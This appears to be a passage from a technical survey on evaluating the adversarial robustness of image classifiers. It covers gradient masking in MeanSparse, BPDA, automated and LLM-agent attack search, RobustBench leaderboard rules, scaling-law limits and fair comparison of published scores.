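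They therefore estimated an average gradient from 20,000 random changes to the current image, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 steps of this attack, robust accuracy was 0.16%. The attack needed about two million evaluations per image, roughly 200 times what AutoAttack needs for an image that survives all four of its attacks. The defence had also made adversarial training worse, since the same training without it leaves robust accuracy far above 0.16%.

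### A recent case: MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took networks that others had adversarially trained and inserted a new operation before the activation functions, leaving the weights unchanged. It works on each channel of the network separately. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one feature appears at each position in the image. One pass over the training set gives the channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the operation then changes each value *a* to

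$$s(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

α sets the width of the band around the mean. The idea is that small variations near the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them.

Suppose a channel has μ = 0.40 and σ = 1, and α = 0.25. Every value from 0.15 to 0.65 becomes 0.40. If the values follow a normal distribution, this affects about 20% of them. For a value of 0.60, the output is 0.40 and the derivative is zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to change the value. But raising it by 0.06 to 0.66 takes it out of the band, and the output jumps by 0.26, from 0.40 to 0.66. APGD can't predict this jump from the gradient.

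Amini and colleagues acknowledged that the operation masks gradients. They added it after training partly because its zero gradients would have obstructed training. Zero gradients also obstruct attacks that rely on gradients. They chose α by searching for the highest robustness that left clean accuracy almost unchanged. If the attack used in such a search cannot overcome the masking, the search may select for masking as well as real robustness.

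On the strongest CIFAR-10 network then available, the operation raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, a record at the time. Amini and colleagues offered two further pieces of evidence, both from a smaller ResNet-18:

- With α = 0.20, accuracy under Square Attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. But APGD reduced the same model to 50.37%, so Square Attack was too weak on this model to settle the matter.
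- An adaptive form of PGD lowered accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the network without the operation. This attack penalised changes to values inside the band, which steers it towards features that the operation leaves alone. It did not restore the gradient through the blocked values.

BPDA restores a usable gradient. RobustBench lists the result of running both versions of APGD with BPDA, but not which stand-in the attack used. With the identity as the stand-in, for example, the attacker would push the value of 0.60 upwards if a larger value helped. Accuracy fell to 73.10%, 2.18 points below the AutoAttack score and 0.61 points below the original network's.

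The same reversal appears in two other RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10. One adds MeanSparse to a different network, and the other adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. For the neural ODE entry, the additional attack ran APGD on the original network and tested the resulting images on the defended one.

| Added component | Original network, best known | Defended network, AutoAttack | Defended network, best known |
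|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

"Best known" means the lowest accuracy that RobustBench lists for the model under any attack. In all three rows, the added component seems to help under AutoAttack but to hurt under the stronger attack. The first reversal is only 61 images out of 10,000, but the two networks share their weights and should agree on most images. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if the networks disagreed on about 970 images or more.

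RobustBench does not mark either MeanSparse result as potentially unreliable. An evaluator who relied on AutoAttack's automatic warnings would probably have accepted both.

In PyTorch, BPDA with the identity takes one extra line:

```python
class MeanSparse(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, mean, std, alpha):        # mean and std: (1, C, 1, 1)
        super().__init__()
        self.register_buffer('mean', mean)
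        self.register_buffer('std', std)
        self.alpha, self.bpda = alpha, False

    def forward(self, a):
        band = (a - self.mean).abs() <= self.alpha * self.std
        out = torch.where(band, self.mean, a)
        if self.bpda:
            out = a + (out - a).detach()         # real output, identity gradient
        return out
```

The evaluator sets `bpda` to true in every copy of the module and runs AutoAttack's `custom` version with `apgd-ce` and `apgd-t`. The evaluator then needs to run a final test on the saved images with `bpda` set to false, because the extra line of code can change the output by a rounding error. The same line works for any step whose input and output have the same shape.

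In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) compared the identity with small trained networks as stand-ins. The identity worked best for JPEG compression, where the trained networks overfitted, but a trained network with a nonlinear layer worked better for thermometer encoding.

### Searching for an attack automatically

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Yao and colleagues automated part of the work. Their program first tries replacing or removing each suitable layer of the defended network and keeps the version that APGD-CE attacks best. It then looks for a sequence of three attacks, with their losses and settings. For each place in the sequence it tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, and retests these on progressively more images. Each new attack in the sequence concentrates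 on images that survived the earlier ones. (The program's name is Adaptive AutoAttack. A separate attack from 2022 has almost the same name.)

On 10 of 24 defences, the program found adversarial examples for 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more images than AutoAttack did. Three of the defences also had attacks that experts had designed by hand:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automatic search | Hand-made attack |
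|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues (2020), a detector | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020), adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Hu and colleagues (2019), a detector | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

The search found a stronger attack than the experts did on one defence and weaker attacks on two. For Xiao and colleagues' defence, Yao and colleagues withheld the type of attack that the experts had used, to see whether the program could find a different one. It did, but the attack it found was weaker. Such a search can only combine the parts it is given, so it helps most against defences that fail in familiar ways.

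### Rivals on adversarially trained models

The gains nearly disappear on ordinary adversarially trained networks. On five of these from RobustBench, the attacks found by Yao and colleagues' program gave robust accuracies between 0.08 points lower and 0.02 points higher than AutoAttack's. These attacks ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as AutoAttack, but finding them took 565 to 761 minutes per model, so each full evaluation took 21% to 67% longer. The search could still save time overall if a developer reused the attack on many similar models.

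Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, did reuse one. They linked attacks in a chain, with each attack starting from the image that the previous one produced, and used a genetic algorithm to choose the chain. The search took three GPU-days on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its result was two targeted attacks of 50 and 25 steps, followed by 125 steps on the CW loss. The same chain then worked on other networks:

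| Defence (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | AutoAttack | Composite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.25% | 49.18% |
| TRADES | 51.28% | 51.19% |
| Pretraining with adversarial training | 54.92% | 54.82% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 59.53% | 59.45% |
| Ding and colleagues (2020) | 41.44% | 40.87% |

The first four gains are 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points, or seven to ten images in 10,000. The reduction in computation is more useful. By Mao and colleagues' count, the chain needs 800 gradient evaluations per image and AutoAttack needs 4,850. They reported larger gains of about two points on ImageNet, but it is unclear how comparable those scores are. They described testing on 1,000 images, and an accuracy such as 19.41% cannot come from exactly 1,000 images.

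Choosing target classes better can also save time. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) runs APGD on wrong classes that it selects by treating the network as almost linear, whereas AutoAttack selects the classes with the highest logits. It reports beating AutoAttack on several robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models and running more than five times as fast. Better targeting has less strength to add on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, because AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes, but trying them in a better order could still find the vulnerable class sooner.

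In 2022, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* proposed building the set of attacks automatically. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, do this with attacks that search for the smallest successful change, as FAB does. If one image needs a change of 5/255 and another needs 9/255, only the second survives at ε = 8/255. One run therefore gives a robust accuracy for every ε. The evaluator sets a limit on passes through the network. Within that limit, a greedy procedure, run in advance on a group of models, repeatedly chooses the attack that gains the most per extra pass.

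Their measure of strength covers the whole range of ε. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the size at which the full pool of attacks reduces accuracy to zero, $\rho(0)$ the clean accuracy, and $A$ the area under the curve of robust accuracy from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. The score of a set of attacks is

$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{set}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{pool}}} .$$

A score of 1 means that the set is as strong as the whole pool at every ε. By this measure, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 test models under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2 they did so on 12 of 13 with a limit of 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. These results are a good reason to use the method when the evaluator wants a full curve over ε. They do not show that the new sets lower accuracy further than AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, since a set can have a better area score because of its results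 at other values of ε.

RobustBench gives more direct evidence that AutoAttack misses little at that size. For 11 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, it lists accuracy under AutoAttack alone and under AutoAttack combined with the MultiTargeted attack. Adding MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points.

### Language models as attackers

A language-model agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack, which a search over ready-made parts cannot do. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* on 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. The agent had to alter 1,000 images within a fixed limit, and it succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

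Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on research code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences. It also broke 13 of the 24 teaching examples. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the teaching examples but fewer of the research defences. Many attempts failed before any attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to accept an image in the required form, and obtained a differentiable version of 22. In one case, the agent replaced a blocked step with a made-up gradient that just summed the pixels, which was nonzero but useless for an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

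These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. The test for success is also strict, since an attack that cut a claimed robust accuracy of 70% to 50% would refute the claim but still count as a failure if clean accuracy were 90%. An evaluator can reasonably ask an agent to draft an adaptive attack, because anyone can check the images it produces, but a failed attempt is not evidence that the defence works.

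### When AutoAttack is enough

The standard version of AutoAttack is enough for a deterministic classifier that uses ordinary layers and gets its robustness entirely from training, if the run produces no warnings and passes the manual checks. A stronger attack will usually lower such a model's score by about a tenth of a point, which matters only when ranking models with nearly equal scores.

The designer of a defence owes readers an adaptive attack in any of these cases:

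- The defence adds or changes a step between the image and the logits, such as a filter, a purifier or an unusual activation function.
- It rejects suspicious images instead of labelling them.
- It makes random choices or runs an optimisation while classifying.
- Its designer tuned it against AutoAttack or APGD.
- AutoAttack printed a warning, or a manual check failed.

When a defence adds a component to an existing network, the adaptive attack should include at least two tests. The first runs APGD on the defended network with a usable gradient through the component, using BPDA if necessary. The second runs APGD on the original network and tests the resulting images on the defended one. An image counts as robust only if both of these attacks and AutoAttack fail on it. If the final score is no higher than the original network's, the evaluation has found no benefit from the component.

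## Comparing a score with published ones

A fair comparison between two robustness scores needs the same images, norm and ε, and equally strong attacks. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench keeps these settings the same for nearly every model. ImageNette has no such leaderboard, so the evaluator has to check the settings in each paper.

### What RobustBench accepts

Croce and colleagues' leaderboards use the usual perturbation limits for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Separate tables list accuracy on common corruptions such as blur, where there is no attacker. To have a defence listed, its designers need a public paper and must share the trained weights, at least with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model based on its designers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark the entry as unverified.

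Three further rules aim to keep out defences that only make standard attacks fail:

- The model's gradients must in general be nonzero. If they are zero, the attacker needs either a black-box attack, which is usually weaker, or BPDA, which is hard to standardise because each defence may need a different stand-in.
- The model must give the same output whenever it receives the same image. For a random model, even an attack with EOT may be too weak, and robust accuracy needs a different definition.
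- The model must not run an optimisation while it classifies. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually need hand-made losses.

These rules exclude random transformations and most diffusion purifiers, so a defence's absence from the table is not evidence against it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard. They considered reliable scores more important than including every defence, and they plan to lift the rules if a reliable standard test appears. The rules still admit some defences that mask gradients, such as Xiao and colleagues' model and MeanSparse.

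### Reading the columns

The "AutoAttack" column gives the standard result, and the "best known" column gives the lowest result from any attack. The table ranks models by the best known figure, which is the tighter upper bound.

The two columns agree for 82 of the 98 defended models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table. For many of these, they may agree only because nobody has submitted a stronger attack. The columns differ slightly for the 11 models with an added MultiTargeted attack, and by 0.37 to 11.1 points for the other five. All five either contain an unusual component or combine several networks.

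Reading the wrong column can change the ranking. *VanillaBench* names MeanSparse as the most robust model because it uses the "AutoAttack" column. MeanSparse is second in the "best known" column.

The "extra data" column marks the use of external images but not generated ones, so a model trained on 300 million generated images is listed as having no extra data. A note under the paper's title gives the number of generated images. Other notes mark seven entries that use ε = 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.

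In April 2026, the top network in this table came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A user who cares more about clean accuracy might prefer MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Both have well below the clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier listed on VanillaBench, which is 99.5%.

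The newest entries date from 2024, so a better model may exist outside the table. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, is not listed. It reports that training a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features consistently improves adversarial training.

### Where the gains came from

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 59.53% in 2019 to 73.71% in 2024. Carmon and colleagues reached the earlier figure by adding 500,000 images from Tiny Images to the training set. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, then used larger networks and a smoother activation function, and averaged the network's weights over training. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) improved data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Wang, Pang and colleagues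 (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the external images with 50 million generated by a diffusion model.

The table below divides the rise into steps. In a name such as WideResNet-28-10, 28 is the number of layers and 10 is a width multiplier.

| Model | Network | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Gain | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% | | |
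| Gowal and colleagues, smaller | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.80% | 3.27 | Better training |
| Gowal and colleagues, larger | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.88% | 3.08 | Larger network |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | 0.70 | Data augmentation |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 4.11 | 50 million generated images |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller | WideResNet-82-8 | 71.59% | 0.90 | More generated images, smaller network |
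| Bartoldson and colleagues, larger | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 2.12 | Larger network, more computation |

By this count, data and network size each account for about 5 of the 14.2 points, and training methods for the other 4. The count is rough because most steps changed several things at once. It also understates the value of data, since Carmon and colleagues' model already used 500,000 extra images. When Gowal and colleagues added the same images to the training of a WideResNet-28-10, its robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 58.41%.

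In Wang and colleagues' tests with one million generated images and the same training length, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.35% and a WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, scored 65.54%. The larger network scored another 5.2 points higher with 50 million images, but it also trained for longer and in larger batches. Image quality also matters. Rebuffi and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 scored 60.73% with one million generated images, and Wang and colleagues raised this to 63.96% with the same number of images from a better generator and almost the same training procedure.

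Changes to the architecture have gained less. Peng and colleagues (2023) modified the WideResNet-70-16 and reached 71.07%, also with 50 million generated images, which is 0.38 points above Wang and colleagues' result. When Wang and colleagues trained one smaller network five times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so random variation between training runs could explain a good part of the lead.

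A paper that proposes a new training method should compare it with an older method on the same network and images. Suppose a new loss scores 66% on a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated images. That is lower than the 67.31% that Wang and colleagues' model scores with the same network and number of images, even though it is well above Carmon and colleagues' 59.53%.

### A ceiling below 100%

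Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation could finish the job. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, with seven levels of image quality, and fitted formulas to the results. One of them is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E .$$

Here *L* is the test loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and training set. *B* and *E* are both lower for higher-quality images. The formula also predicted the losses well for two sets of generated images that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used to fit it.

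The best use of more training computation is to increase both *N* and *D*. With good images and ten times as much computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and trained on about 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-82-8 used the same training computation and scored 0.9 points higher with less than a third of the parameters.

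The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the 73.71% model needed. The prediction extends far beyond the data, covers only WideResNets and relies on converting a loss into an accuracy, so the exact level is uncertain. The conclusion that scaling alone is impractical is more reliable, because it would hold even if the estimated number of operations were far off.

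To interpret the predicted limit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on the originals. If people also labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

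Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

The 727 invalid images conflict with the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the true label intact. A classifier that labelled all of them as people do would be wrong according to the benchmark, so it could score at most 92.73%. A score much closer to 100% might therefore mean that the classifier labels these images differently from people. The gap between 73.71% and 100% overstates how far the best model is from human performance.

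The human figure is a rough estimate, based on only three researchers from one team. The attack was aimed at a network, so one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. Some of the researchers' mistakes were also unrelated to the attack, since they mislabelled about one in nine of the original images.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%. That figure is not comparable with the leaderboard scores, which use all 10,000 images. It is also not a standard for judging other models, because an attack on another network might make different images invalid.

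### Published scores on ImageNette

RobustBench has no ImageNette leaderboard. Mo and colleagues provide the most useful AutoAttack results for ImageNette, because they tested many networks under the same conditions. The table shows their best result for each of four types of transformer, alongside the result for the random-transformation defence that Sitawarin and colleagues tested.

| Model | ε | Input size | Pretrained on ImageNet | Test images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
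|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, Mo and colleagues | 8/255 | Probably 224×224 | Yes | 500 | 97.20% | 76.20% |
| ConViT-B, Mo and colleagues | 8/255 | Probably 224×224 | Yes | 500 | 95.20% | 70.60% |
| ViT-B, Mo and colleagues | 8/255 | Probably 224×224 | Yes | 500 | 95.00% | 69.60% |
| DeiT-S, Mo and colleagues | 8/255 | Probably 224×224 | Yes | 500 | 91.00% | 65.80% |
| Random transformations, Sitawarin and colleagues | 16/255 | 224×224 | Yes | 1,000 | 89.04% | 85.46% |

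The first four rows can be compared with one another. The defence in the last row has the highest AutoAttack score, even though ε was twice as large. But a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 6.34%, so sorting the table by AutoAttack score would put the least robust model first.

Mo and colleagues trained these four transformers with their basic recipe, but early in training they also randomly blocked gradients through some attention layers and removed the attacker's changes from some image patches. For Swin-B, these additions raised robust accuracy from 74.60% to 76.20%, a gain of eight images out of 500. They tried several lengths for this early phase and kept the best for each network. If they chose the length by accuracy on the same 500 images, the reported gain is probably too high.

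Other ImageNette papers differ from these results in at least one important setting:

- *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) trained its networks without pretraining and reports accuracies of 38.01% and 42.49% for its method on two of them. Much of the gap from Mo and colleagues' scores could come from pretraining.
- *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* used the current version of the set and enlarged the images to 240×240 or 260×260 pixels for two of its networks. At 260×260, an attacker can alter 35% more pixel values than at 224×224.
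- *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, from 2025, used weaker attacks, so its scores may be higher than AutoAttack would give.
- *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, from 2026, tested networks trained on at most 50 synthetic images per class. At ε = 8/255, one method with ten images per class had an accuracy of 0.4% under one attack and 12.1% under another.

When a paper reports only PGD accuracy, Mo and colleagues' results give some idea of how much lower its AutoAttack accuracy might be. On the ten transformers trained with both additions, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0.2 to 2.4 points higher than under AutoAttack on ImageNette, and 3.6 to 4.4 points higher on CIFAR-10. The gap depends on the training method, so subtracting a fixed amount is unreliable. With MART, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images, one ImageNette transformer scored 41.80%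 under PGD and 35.40% under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues found a larger gap on CIFAR-10, where a MART network scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

The best substitute for a leaderboard is a baseline tested alongside the new defence. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture and pretraining, attacked on the same images at the same ε, is a more informative comparison than a score from another paper.

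### A comparison that looks like progress

Suppose that Paper A, from 2022, trains a transformer on ImageNette and reports 66.0% robust accuracy. Paper B, from 2026, trains the same transformer by a new method and reports 79.0%, a lead of 13 points. Both papers and all their numbers are invented. Their settings are:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | AutoAttack | PGD, 20 steps |
| ε | 8/255 | 4/255 |
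| Dataset version | Old | Current |
| Test images | 500 | 3,925 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | Yes | Yes |

An evaluator obtains Paper B's code and network and removes the differences one at a time:

| Test of Paper B's method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published | 79.0% |
| With ε = 8/255 | 69.5% |
| With AutoAttack as well | 67.8% |
| Retrained and tested on the old version of ImageNette | 65.4% |

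Doubling ε removes 9.5 points of the lead, and the stronger attack removes another 1.7. The last test requires retraining because the old test images overlap with the current training set. Using the old version also removes the overlap with the pretraining images.

Paper B's method now gets 327 of the 500 images right, compared with 330 for Paper A's. A difference of three images is too small to show that either method is better. Paper B's published score could be correct for its own settings, but it is not evidence of progress over Paper A.

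### The objection to small pixel changes

Even a fair comparison may give little information about real attackers. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter could rotate it, change its colours, cover part of it or choose another picture, and has no reason to keep every pixel value within 8/255 of the original. Few real systems classify 32×32 images like those in CIFAR-10.

Croce and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use. The claim that it is necessary makes sense for an attacker who can edit the image file, since anyone who can make large changes to the pixels can also make small ones. The claim is weaker for an attacker who can only place an object in front of a camera.

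They defend the benchmark mainly by arguing that ℓp robustness has uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. They also found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on similar photographs from other sources. This finding is weaker support than it seems, because the more robust models often had higher clean accuracy too, and we would expect a better classifier to do well on all these tests.

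The same study found that most of the ℓ∞-robust models were underconfident. Before any correction, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary model. They were also worse at recognising images unlike those in their training set.

Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images show a different problem with the limit. The limit excludes a slight rotation, even though a rotated horse still looks like a horse, but allows some changes that stop people from recognising the horse. The researchers propose removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that must preserve what the picture shows.
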